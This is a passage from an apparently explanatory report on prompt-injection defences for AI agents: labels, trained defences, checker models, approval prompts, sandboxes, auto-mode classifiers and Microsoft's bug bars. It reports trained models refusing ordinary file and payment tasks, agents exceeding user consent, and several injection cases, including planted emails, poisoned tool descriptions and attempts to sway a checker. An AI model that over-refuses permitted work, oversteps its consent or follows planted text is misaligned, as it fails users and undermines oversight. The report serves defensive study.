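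| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

Earlier papers compared the defended agent with the first column. FIDES with GPT-5 scores about 15 percentage points lower than that baseline, but 22 points higher than an ordinary agent that must also work without approvals.

The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise do. For someone who leaves approval prompts on, FIDES reduces interruptions. But someone who has turned them off, as LayerX's researchers probably had, already has an unprotected agent that completes 72.3% of the tasks without interruption. For that person the earlier comparison is the fair one, and FIDES lowers the completion rate by 15 points. Vendors presumably worry about such users, who would notice the failures but might never notice the protection.

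### Telling the agent about the rules

Even by the old comparison, Prudentia with GPT-5 does not reduce task completion. It completes 72.7% of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 72.3% for the unprotected agent.

FIDES doesn't tell the planning model the rules, so the model may open a hidden email it didn't need to read, and the harness may then block its next call. Prudentia uses the same labels and checks, but it states the rules in the tool descriptions and has the model keep track of its own label. Before opening hidden text, the model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text, which the paper calls endorsement. If the user agrees, the harness relabels the text as trusted.

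Suppose an email contains a ten-item to-do list, and each item needs a consequential call. An agent that opened the email in the ordinary way would need ten approvals. If the user vouches for the email once, the agent can do all ten items without asking again.

Endorsement addresses LayerX's complaint better than the "Allow always" button does, because it covers one text instead of one tool, and the user can read the text before deciding. But if nine of the ten items are real and an attacker added the last, a user who skims the email endorses all ten, while separate approvals would have shown the bad one on its own. Endorsing a long email and approving one call each add one intervention to the load.

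In one published run, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. Neither task requires a consequential tool call, so the model opens the texts, accepts an untrusted context and answers without interrupting the user. The inbox holds two equally untrusted emails about the password, one from an AOL address. The model chooses the more plausible sender, but the rules would not have stopped it from giving the user a criminal's link, because they apply to tool calls and not to answers.

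With GPT-5, Prudentia reduced the intervention load from 52.0 to 7.3, or roughly one intervention for every eleven completed tasks. It completed 79.5% of tasks when the user would intervene at most once per task, compared with 80.0% when interventions were unlimited.

These are strong results, with some qualifications:

- **The model matters.** With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks than FIDES without approvals, and both completed fewer than the ordinary agent even when approvals were unlimited. Planning around rules seems to need a model that reasons well, which should favour current models over the ones in the table.
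- **People made no mistakes.** The AgentDojo runs contained no attacks. The authors assumed that users would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one.
- **The work costs more.** With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 0.4 cents with labels alone, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. The authors had not tried to reduce this.
- **The evaluation was not independent.** Six of the paper's eight authors also worked on FIDES.

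Kolluri and colleagues did include attacks in a second test, WASP, which uses simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks in every setting. With o3-mini on Reddit, Prudentia completed 58.3% of tasks against the ordinary agent's 25.0%, because the planted instructions no longer distracted the model. But the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither required the agent to read outside text.

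### Defences trained into the model

A vendor can also train the model to disregard planted instructions. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) claims that this training drastically reduces completed work, even though it needs no labels, rules or extra approvals. Its summary reports that defended models ran out of time on 99% of tasks, compared with 13% for undefended ones.

The tests covered StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, which is Meta's own version of SecAlign. StruQ separates instructions from data with tags and trains the model to respect the separation. SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the one that declines a planted instruction over the one that carries it out. The models used were Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all far smaller than the models commercial agents typically use.

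Each agent attempted the 97 AgentDojo tasks in at most ten steps each. The researchers added an attack-like phrase to roughly 30% of the tool results to test whether suspicious wording alone would disrupt the agent. When a model refused to act or wrote a call that the harness could not read, the harness prompted it to try again.

| Model | Training | Failed at the first step | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
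| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% |

The headline comparison of 99% with 13% uses figures from different models. Mistral with SecAlign ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, and Llama-3 without training did so on 13%. The increases with SecAlign are still large when each model is compared with its own untrained version, from 49.5% to 99.0% on Mistral and from 13.4% to 36.1% on Llama-3.

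The scoring of completed tasks is also doubtful. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing with a correct result, but their figures look more like the share of tasks the agent declared finished. In every row, the completion rate and the rate of running out of steps add up to 100%, which would mean that no agent ever finished a task with a wrong answer, and that is hard to believe of models this small. The figures would also mean that the untrained Llama-3-8B solved 86.6% of AgentDojo, well ahead of the 72.3% that Kolluri and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

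The first-step failures are better evidence because they don't depend on how the final answer was scored, and they happen before the agent has read anything from outside. When asked to find the quarterly report in a documents folder, Llama-3 with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed tools for doing so. Mistral with SecAlign checked a bank balance correctly, then refused nine times to make the transfer the user had asked for. These models had learned to avoid whole kinds of work, such as handling files or money. Agents could sometimes recover, since Llama-3 with StruQ failed at the first step on 77.3% of tasks but ran out of steps on only 19.6%.

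Li and Zhao also claim that the training made the models less secure. The summary mentions 1,000 adversarial prompts, but the appendix describes 500 adversarial and 500 harmless ones. The main security figures come from a selection of 350 prompts, including 160 that the researchers chose because undefended models had refused them and defended models had complied. On this selection, the untrained Llama-3 refused 82.7% of the attacks and the trained versions refused 26.7% and 37.4%, but choosing prompts this way made such a result almost inevitable. Li and Zhao say the selection is meant to reveal kinds of failure, not to estimate overall performance.

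Many of the prompts also test something other than prompt injection. One openly makes a harmful request, to delete a user's account "as part of QA testing", instead of hiding the instruction in a tool's output. Training a model to ignore instructions in data wouldn't necessarily make it refuse such a request.

Meta SecAlign is the paper's own counterexample. It ran out of steps on 14.4% of tasks, one point more than the untrained Llama-3, though it builds on the slightly newer Llama-3.1. When the researchers marked tool results as outside data, as Meta intended, it completed 89.7% of tasks. They count the model's lack of warnings about the planted phrases as a failure, but a model that ignored the phrases and did its job would also give no warning. The study is good evidence that careless training can cripple a small agent and that single-question tests may miss the damage. It doesn't show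 that training must cause this damage, and it offers little evidence about the far larger models used in products.

### Defences that report small losses

Several defences from 2026 put a checker between the agent and its tools, reportedly with almost no loss of completed work. For example, *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, with an average loss of 1.45% in completed work.

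AgentVisor's checker is a second language model that receives the user's request and a summary of the tool calls so far, but not the raw text from outside. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user named. If a call fails the check, the checker returns the reason and the agent tries once more.

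AgentVisor loses few completed tasks mostly because it gives the agent a second try. When the researchers removed the second try and only blocked bad calls, the agent completed 13.3% of its tasks under indirect attack, down from 66.7%. Prudentia and SecureGARD, by Xiong and colleagues, use the same effect, since an agent that is told why an action is forbidden can often find a permitted way to finish the task. However, AgentVisor runs the revised call without checking it again.

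The 1.45% figure matches the average of two GPT-4o results without attacks, a loss of 2.9 points on a set of language exercises and no loss on AgentDojo. The language exercises test attacks by the user and don't involve tools, so only the AgentDojo result applies to agents. That result is better than the headline figure, but it rests on little data. Every AgentDojo completion rate without attacks in the paper is a multiple of 2.5%, which 40 tasks would produce and 97 would not. With 40 tasks, a difference of one or two would be hard to distinguish from chance. The agent also took about 1.4 times as long, and under the simplest kind of attack its completion rate fell from 76.2% to 65.2%.

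The attacks were texts people had written in advance, plus one simple attempt to persuade the checker not to do its job. Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt. AgentVisor's checker is harder for attackers to influence than a filter because it doesn't read the outside text, but it is still a language model making a judgement and doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that labels do.

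SecureGARD relies more on fixed rules. For each proposed call, it looks up which facts must hold first and checks whether a reliable source has confirmed them. If a fact is unconfirmed, the call waits, and the agent may look for evidence. In the paper's example, a user wants to send a payroll file to Dora, and a planted email supplies an address and claims that someone has already verified it. SecureGARD doesn't treat the email as a reliable source, so the agent looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address. SecureGARD then forbids the original call.

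No attack succeeded against SecureGARD in any of the three benchmarks Xiong and colleagues used. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it completed 58.8% of tasks, 8.6 percentage points fewer than the undefended agent. In 26 of 477 attacked runs, the defended agent carried out an action that served the attacker's goal, though it never achieved the whole goal.

The guarantees of CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia do not cover malicious tools, which can return a false error message telling the agent to use a different tool. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a plan fixed in advance is then useless, because the agent cannot adapt when a step fails. In the paper's tests, agents with rigid defences typically completed under 12% of tasks when under attack. The paper's own system, which tries out possible next steps and checks them before committing to one, more than doubled that rate but let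 through roughly 8% to 12% of the attacks that came from tools.

Attackers can also poison tool descriptions. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that one poisoned description can make an agent misuse a different, legitimate tool, and that several existing defences handle this attack poorly. Their defence separates a tool from descriptions that may have influenced its use and has the model plan with each group on its own. They report that it preserves the agent's usefulness but uses about 1.5 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

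### Tests in which the agent has to follow what it reads

AgentVisor would probably do worse when the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list than on most AgentDojo tasks. Its checker has to decide whether a payment serves the user's goal. When the goal is "do everything on this list", that depends on what the list contains, and the checker receives at most a short summary of it. All these defences have some version of this problem, so the measured drop in completed tasks depends on how many such tasks the benchmark includes.

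*AgentDyn*, with its helpful outside instructions, comes closer to such work. It has 60 tasks in shopping, programming and daily life, and the agent has to change its plans along the way. Xiong and colleagues ran the same defences on it and on AgentDojo. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Defence | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | *AgentDyn*, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | *AgentDyn*, Qwen3.8-Flash |
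|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Tool Filter | 59.5% | 6.7% | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 45.3% | 6.7% | 67.3% | 15.0% |
| DRIFT | 57.3% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 11.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.3% | 0.0% | 29.1% | 0.0% |
| SecureGARD | 58.8% | 20.0% | 61.4% | 26.7% |

(Tool Filter removes tools that seem irrelevant to the request, Progent enforces written rules about what each tool may do, and DRIFT adjusts its rules as the task proceeds.)

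With GPT-4o-mini, the agent defended by SecureGARD completed 87% as many tasks as the undefended agent on AgentDojo, but only 43% as many on *AgentDyn* (12 instead of 28). CaMeL let no attacks through, but an agent can easily achieve that by completing no tasks, and CaMeL completed none on *AgentDyn* with either model.

Part of the drop has other causes. The tasks are harder, as the undefended scores show. SecureGARD had learned its rules from AgentDojo tasks, and nobody adapted those rules to the new tasks. CaMeL's zero may partly reflect missing rules, since Ma and colleagues left it out of their own *AgentDyn* tests because, they said, it needs extensive rules written for each group of tasks. They mention that the original *AgentDyn* paper also reported zero for CaMeL with every model. The missing rules are a problem for vendors too, because users keep adding connectors and somebody would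 have to write rules for each one.

Even *AgentDyn* contains few action-open tasks, the most exposed kind. Ma and colleagues classify 12 of its 60 tasks as action-open, 30 as param-open and 18 as fully specified. Only one of the 12 action-open tasks is a shopping task.

The benchmarks seem to contain too few tasks that depend on what the agent reads, at least for judging a general assistant. The most encouraging results come from AgentDojo and WASP, and Kolluri and colleagues did not test Prudentia on *AgentDyn*. Endorsement might help Prudentia there. But its rules require at least one intervention before an agent can carry out consequential items from an untrusted to-do list, so better planning would not make such tasks fully autonomous. For an agent with a narrow job, such as filing invoices in a set format, AgentDojo may already be a fair guide, and labels could reduce task completion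 only slightly.

The Qwen3.8-Flash results show why a vendor might still decline to add a defence like SecureGARD. On *AgentDyn*, the undefended agent completed 44 of the 60 tasks, and 2.2% of the attacks succeeded. With SecureGARD, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 16 tasks. Few people would accept that trade in a personal assistant, though a bank might accept it for an agent that moves money. However, the 2.2% comes from a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who kept adjusting the text might succeed considerably more often.

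## Approval prompts, defaults and what users do with them

Even automatic defences leave some decisions to a person, and Kolluri and colleagues tested theirs as if that person never made mistakes. Real users approve almost every prompt, and in an Anthropic experiment they stopped fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Vendors have responded by offering settings that reduce the number of prompts.

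### Five settings

Claude Code offers all five of the settings below, and much of the evidence comes from its users.

| Setting | What the user sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | A prompt before each action that could change something | The user stops reading, or can't tell what the command does |
| Always allow a named tool | One prompt, then no more for that tool | The permission outlasts the task and covers calls the user never imagined |
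| Allow inside a sandbox | A prompt only when the agent tries to reach something outside | The agent damages what is inside, or sends data over a permitted connection |
| Let a classifier decide | Usually nothing, but a prompt after repeated blocks | The classifier misjudges what the user wanted |
| Never ask | The agent's work, without prompts | Nothing stands between a mistake or an attack and its effects |

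Standing rules for shell commands are often broader than they look. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program is almost as broad as one that allows every command, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. The report says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules like the Python one. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share with an almost unlimited rule could be about 48% or about 24%.

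### How closely people read prompts

The same Anthropic article reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. Both figures are Anthropic's own. Most commands are harmless and users are right to approve them, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently do push back when they care about the question and can judge it.

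Anthropic's experiment is more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. The decline during a session is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who saw the most prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

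Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, an independent study based on self-reports. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

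Prompts do sometimes make users examine a request. Another interviewee's agent asked to delete the C drive, which normally holds the whole system on a Windows computer, and the interviewee asked the agent why. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That figure may not reflect how users in general behave, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and online communities, and people tend to overstate their diligence.

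An approval prompt is of little use if the user can't tell from it what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These counts don't measure how often prompts prevented damage, since people rarely report damage that was avoided.

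These problems predate agents. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people paid limited attention to Android permission requests and often misunderstood them, and that security warnings lost their effect when repeated. Agents make the judgement harder because the user has to work out both what a newly written command does and whether it belongs to the task.

### What changes with experience

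People also turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of this difference may come from who the users are. The data covers only people who had joined in the previous five months, and anyone who reaches 750 sessions in that time is an unusually heavy user.

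Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

That is a plausible way to manage quality, but it is less reassuring about security, because the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical information (32%) and because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). A person who is watching can redirect Claude after it starts writing bad code, but a deletion or a data leak may be over before they notice.

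### Rules that users write themselves

If people tire of approving actions one by one, they could set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

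One group approved every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the users, including all seven that overreached. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time |
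|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model decided first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected, mainly because they put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve everything one by one. Part of the gap arose because the most cautious rule-writers had already chosen "never" for some categories and didn't see those prompts. That can't explain all of it, because the 39.6% in the table includes the actions those rules blocked. Perhaps having just written rules made people feel they had already done the checking, but Yan compared whole designs and can't isolate the reason.

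The result needs some caution because Yan added later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so the assignment was not fully random. That group's disadvantage against the model-assisted group was also no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study counts approving $12 of travel insurance as a failure because the task didn't call for it, but the user may simply want the insurance. This is a fair test of whether a prompt keeps an agent to its task, but a poor test of whether the user was harmed.

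Standing approvals could also be narrower. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called ConLeash on 16 people. According to Yan, it reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and the details of the call, so permission to write to one folder need not extend to another.

### Why fewer prompts could protect more

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, one of them harmful. The user reads 20 of the prompts and clicks "Allow" on the rest without reading them. If the harmful request looks like any other, the user has at most a one in ten chance of stopping it, and a lower chance if they might read it and miss the danger.

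Now suppose the vendor removes 84% of the prompts, leaving 32, and the user still reads 20. Let *s* be the chance that the harmful request is among those that still cause a prompt. The chance of stopping it is then at most

*s* × 20/32 = 0.625*s*

If the vendor always keeps the prompt for the harmful request (*s* = 1), the limit rises from 10% to 62.5%. If the vendor keeps it half the time, the limit is about 31%. The two designs break even at *s* = 0.16, the rate the vendor would get by deleting 84% of the prompts at random. So on these assumptions, any selection that beats chance improves the user's odds.

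The assumption that the user keeps reading through 20 prompts is doubtful. Yan's second group saw fewer prompts than the first, though these still covered every overreaching action, and it blocked slightly less. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and Anthropic's testers performed worst only after 50. The advantage of fewer prompts should therefore appear in long sessions, which neither experiment compared directly.

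Choosing prompts well is also difficult. One approach is to learn from the user's past decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how people decide so that software can decide for them. A system that learned from a tired user's clicks would learn to approve, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

### Sandboxing in place of prompts

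Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Inside the sandbox, Claude Code can run commands without asking, but it can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. If it tries to reach anything else, the user sees a prompt.

A sandbox has to limit both network access and file changes, because an agent with free network access could send out the user's login keys, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox. The operating system enforces these limits on the command and on every program the command starts, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone understanding the command. If the program started by LayerX's calendar entry had run in such a sandbox, it could still have ruined the working folder, but not the rest of the computer.

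Anthropic's claim that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" is too strong. The folder that the sandboxed agent can access may contain the user's most valuable work. If an approved server accepts uploads from anyone, stolen data can also leave through that server. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic later examined its own failures at trust boundaries and along permitted outgoing connections, and revised the designs.

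The reduction in prompts may not carry over to other work either. Anthropic's staff presumably used the sandbox mostly for programming, where the files sit in one folder. An assistant that handles the user's mail, calendar and printer does much of its work outside any such boundary. Anthropic concedes in its account of auto mode that sandboxes need a lot of upkeep, because users have to configure each new capability, and that tasks requiring the network or the host machine break the isolation.

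### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. It doesn't review file reads, edits inside the project folder, or calls that the user's own narrower rules allow. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool results or the agent's explanations, so instructions planted in an email or the agent's own arguments can't persuade it.

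The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do.

Anthropic's own tests of the full system gave these error rates:

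- It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees.
- It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use but also the least precise. It is based on nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

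In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it had allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

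Outside evidence is less favourable to auto mode. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these actions never reached the classifier because the agent made the change by editing a project file. The 81% figure doesn't estimate the ordinary miss rate, since ambiguous requests are the hardest case, but people do make such requests.

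"Take care of it" was one. Even so, auto mode would probably have blocked LayerX's attack if it had taken place in Claude Code, because auto mode blocks running code copied from an outside source by default. Nobody seems to have reported testing this.

Trajectory Labs found that no injection succeeded in auto mode, but this was due almost entirely to the Claude models rather than the classifier. According to Anthropic, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models without any permission checks.

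### LayerX's comparison with other products

Paz claims that Copilot, Atlas and Comet ask before going beyond the user's instruction and that Claude's extensions do not. LayerX left this comparison out of its report, and there is no public record of the requests he used or how many times he ran them. Nobody appears to have tested the claim independently.

In the resignation-letter attack that OpenAI disclosed, Atlas apparently sent the letter without asking the user first. This is some evidence that at least one version of Atlas did not always ask.

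Eyal Arazi, LayerX's head of product strategy, made a better argument to CSO Online, that most rival agents work inside a browser. The operating system keeps the browser apart from the user's files, so an attacker who hijacks one of these agents can't run programs on the computer. They would have this advantage even if none of the products ever asked for permission. A fair test of which products ask for permission would therefore have to use a task all four can do, such as sending an email, with each product on its default settings.

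Trajectory Labs compared two vendors under controlled conditions, but it tested programming agents and counted successful attacks rather than approval prompts. In a Codex mode that resembles auto mode, 5.83% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Anthropic paid for this test and LayerX ran its own, so both rankings need independent confirmation.

### What a default can do that a warning cannot

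A protection is opt-in if users have to switch it on and opt-out if they have it until they switch it off. Claude Code's sandbox was opt-in when Anthropic launched it, and users had to type a command to start it. Approval prompts were opt-out. Auto mode began as opt-in, and on 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on, so that their administrators had time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, but the announcement did not mention desktop extensions.

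A warning helps only the people who read it, remember it and act on it at the right moment, while a default also applies to people who never open the settings. Claude Code asked for permission by default. In Anthropic's February figures, newer users kept some form of asking in about 80% of their sessions, but the most experienced users kept it in fewer than 60%. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions began with every permission check switched off. The best argument for auto mode is that a safe default that annoys people eventually drives some of them to the least safe setting available.

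An opt-out default also applies to people who were better off before. In its account of how auto mode works, Anthropic wrote that the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. A few months later it was the default for everyone who had not chosen their own setting. If 13.6% is anywhere near the real rate at which people catch dangerous commands, the change protects far more users than it harms. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but users can ignore that advice, as they can any warning.

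Claude Desktop also asked for approval by default, but this didn't protect a user who had clicked "Allow always" weeks earlier. If that permission had expired by default at the end of each session, LayerX's calendar entry would have triggered a prompt. The user might still have approved it, but a command to download and run a program would have looked odd during a calendar task.

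## How a vendor tests whether a behaviour is a defect

A vendor has to decide whether a researcher's report describes a defect before it changes a default in response. Microsoft publishes the procedure it uses for Windows, and an outsider can apply most of it.

Microsoft asks two questions about each reported flaw:

1. Does the flaw violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature?
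2. Is the flaw severe enough to meet the bar for servicing?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance, where "commercially reasonable". If either answer is no, it considers fixing the flaw in the next version of Windows and by default does not fix it in the current one. It may make exceptions in either direction.

A security boundary separates code and data that have different levels of trust. Microsoft names ten of them for Windows, such as the separation between one user's account and another's. Any component it has not named is not a boundary by default. Other protections fall into further groups:

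| Kind of protection | Example | What Microsoft does if someone gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | One user cannot read or change another user's data | Intends to fix it, if it is severe enough |
| Security feature | BitLocker encrypts the disk, so nobody can read it while the computer is off | Intends to fix it, if it is severe enough |
| Defence in depth | User Account Control asks before a program changes the system | Nothing by default |
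| Declared non-boundary | Administrators can tamper with the core of the operating system | Nothing by default |

Microsoft leaves the defence-in-depth features unpatched on the grounds that bypassing one does no direct harm. To cause harm, the attacker must also have broken through a real boundary or tricked the user.

### User Account Control

User Account Control (UAC) shows a prompt when a Windows program requests administrator rights, which would let it change the whole system. Microsoft introduced it in Windows Vista because most people had been running every program with those rights.

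Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, a 2007 blog post, explains why User Account Control (UAC) is not a security boundary. When an administrator approves the prompt, the program gains extra rights but still runs in the same account as the user's other programs. They can conveniently share files, but an ordinary program can also alter a file that the privileged program will later load. The post defines a boundary as a wall that code and data cannot pass unless a security policy authorises it. UAC had known gaps, so ways round it, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs". People who wanted a real boundary could do risky work in a separate account.

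Critics challenged this position in early 2009. Microsoft had reduced the number of UAC prompts in the test version of Windows 7, and the critics showed that a program could turn off the remaining ones by sending fake keystrokes to the UAC settings window. In *Update on UAC*, Jon DeVaan replied for the Windows team that this was not a vulnerability, because nobody had shown how malicious software could get onto the computer without the user's consent, and because UAC was not a security boundary.

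Microsoft gave way about three hours after insisting that the behaviour was "by design", according to istartedsomething's *Microsoft changes Windows 7 UAC control* (2009), a post on a technology blog. Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced two changes. The settings window would run with administrator rights, so fake keystrokes from ordinary programs could no longer reach it. Microsoft described this as a bug fix it had already planned. Windows would also ask for confirmation whenever anything tried to change the UAC level, and Microsoft credited that change to the complaints. Microsoft accepted an "inconsistency" in its model but still did not call the behaviour a vulnerability. It compared the setting to a password, which people have to enter before they can change it.

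The larger weakness remained. *Windows Administrator Protection*, by a member of Google's security research team Project Zero, cites a public collection of 81 techniques for bypassing UAC. Microsoft has fixed some of them in major updates without acknowledging it, but others still work on Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known techniques.

Microsoft eventually built a replacement for UAC, Administrator Protection, which runs privileged programs in a separate hidden account and always shows a prompt. Microsoft calls it a security boundary and promises to fix any security bugs reported in it. The Project Zero researcher found nine ways round it, including some long-standing UAC techniques, and Microsoft fixed all nine. Those older techniques had never qualified for a security fix before, because Microsoft had treated UAC as an extra layer and not as a boundary. In December 2025 Microsoft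 disabled Administrator Protection while it dealt with a compatibility problem.

### How Microsoft rates prompt injection

To answer the second question, about severity, Microsoft uses bug bars, which are published tables for rating reported flaws. It has a separate one for AI systems. In a copy from June 2026, Microsoft sorts prompt injection by what the attacker achieves:

| What the injected text does | What the victim has to do | Classification |
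|---|---|---|
| Steals another user's data or takes a privileged action on their behalf | Nothing ("zero click") | Critical |
| The same | Something, such as one click | Important |
| Only changes what the model writes | | Content issue, with no severity rating |

Microsoft decides only whether a content issue is in or out of scope for investigation.

Microsoft used a different test when it introduced the AI bug bar in 2023. According to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, getting text into a prompt was a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. The current definition requires a specific security impact. That suits agents better, because it can be hard to say whether an agent has left its task. A user who tells Claude to "take care of" a calendar entry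 has arguably made the entry part of the task, but there is little doubt that a stranger's program can harm a computer.

The line between actions and output is still hard to draw. Suppose a user asks an assistant for their password-reset link, and a planted email leads it to give them a criminal's link instead. The attacker has only changed an answer, so this looks like a content issue. Once the user clicks the link and types in a password, though, the attacker may have the account. Microsoft could reasonably count the click as user interaction and rate the whole attack Important, but the table doesn't make that obvious.

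One rule in Microsoft's bug bar for Windows is also relevant to agents. If an attacker can combine a flaw with intended behaviour to achieve something worse, Microsoft rates the flaw by the worse result. For instance, a flaw that normally gives extra rights to a program already on the computer would count as remote code execution if an intended feature let an outsider trigger it.

The same reasoning fits a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. Microsoft found that a single prompt could make an agent start a program on the computer it ran on, and remarked that the agent "simply did what it was designed to do". But the framework also contained an ordinary programming mistake. According to PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)*, it passed text that an attacker could control to a function that executes Python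 code. Microsoft disclosed the flaw with a patch in May 2026. The flaw has a CVE identifier and a severity score of 9.8.

LayerX's attack doesn't seem to involve such a mistake, because both tools worked as intended. Microsoft's rule raises the rating of an existing flaw, so it can't turn two intended behaviours into a flaw.

The second rule is that, for software on a user's own computer, Microsoft generally reserves Critical for attacks that succeed without warnings or prompts. A prompt can lower the rating to Important, and Microsoft says it ignores the prompt's quality and how likely users are to click through it. This keeps ratings consistent but can understate an attack's severity. For example, most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to refuse a dangerous command despite a prompt.

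### The calendar attack under Microsoft's rules

None of these rules bind Anthropic, but applying them to the calendar attack shows where the disagreement lies.

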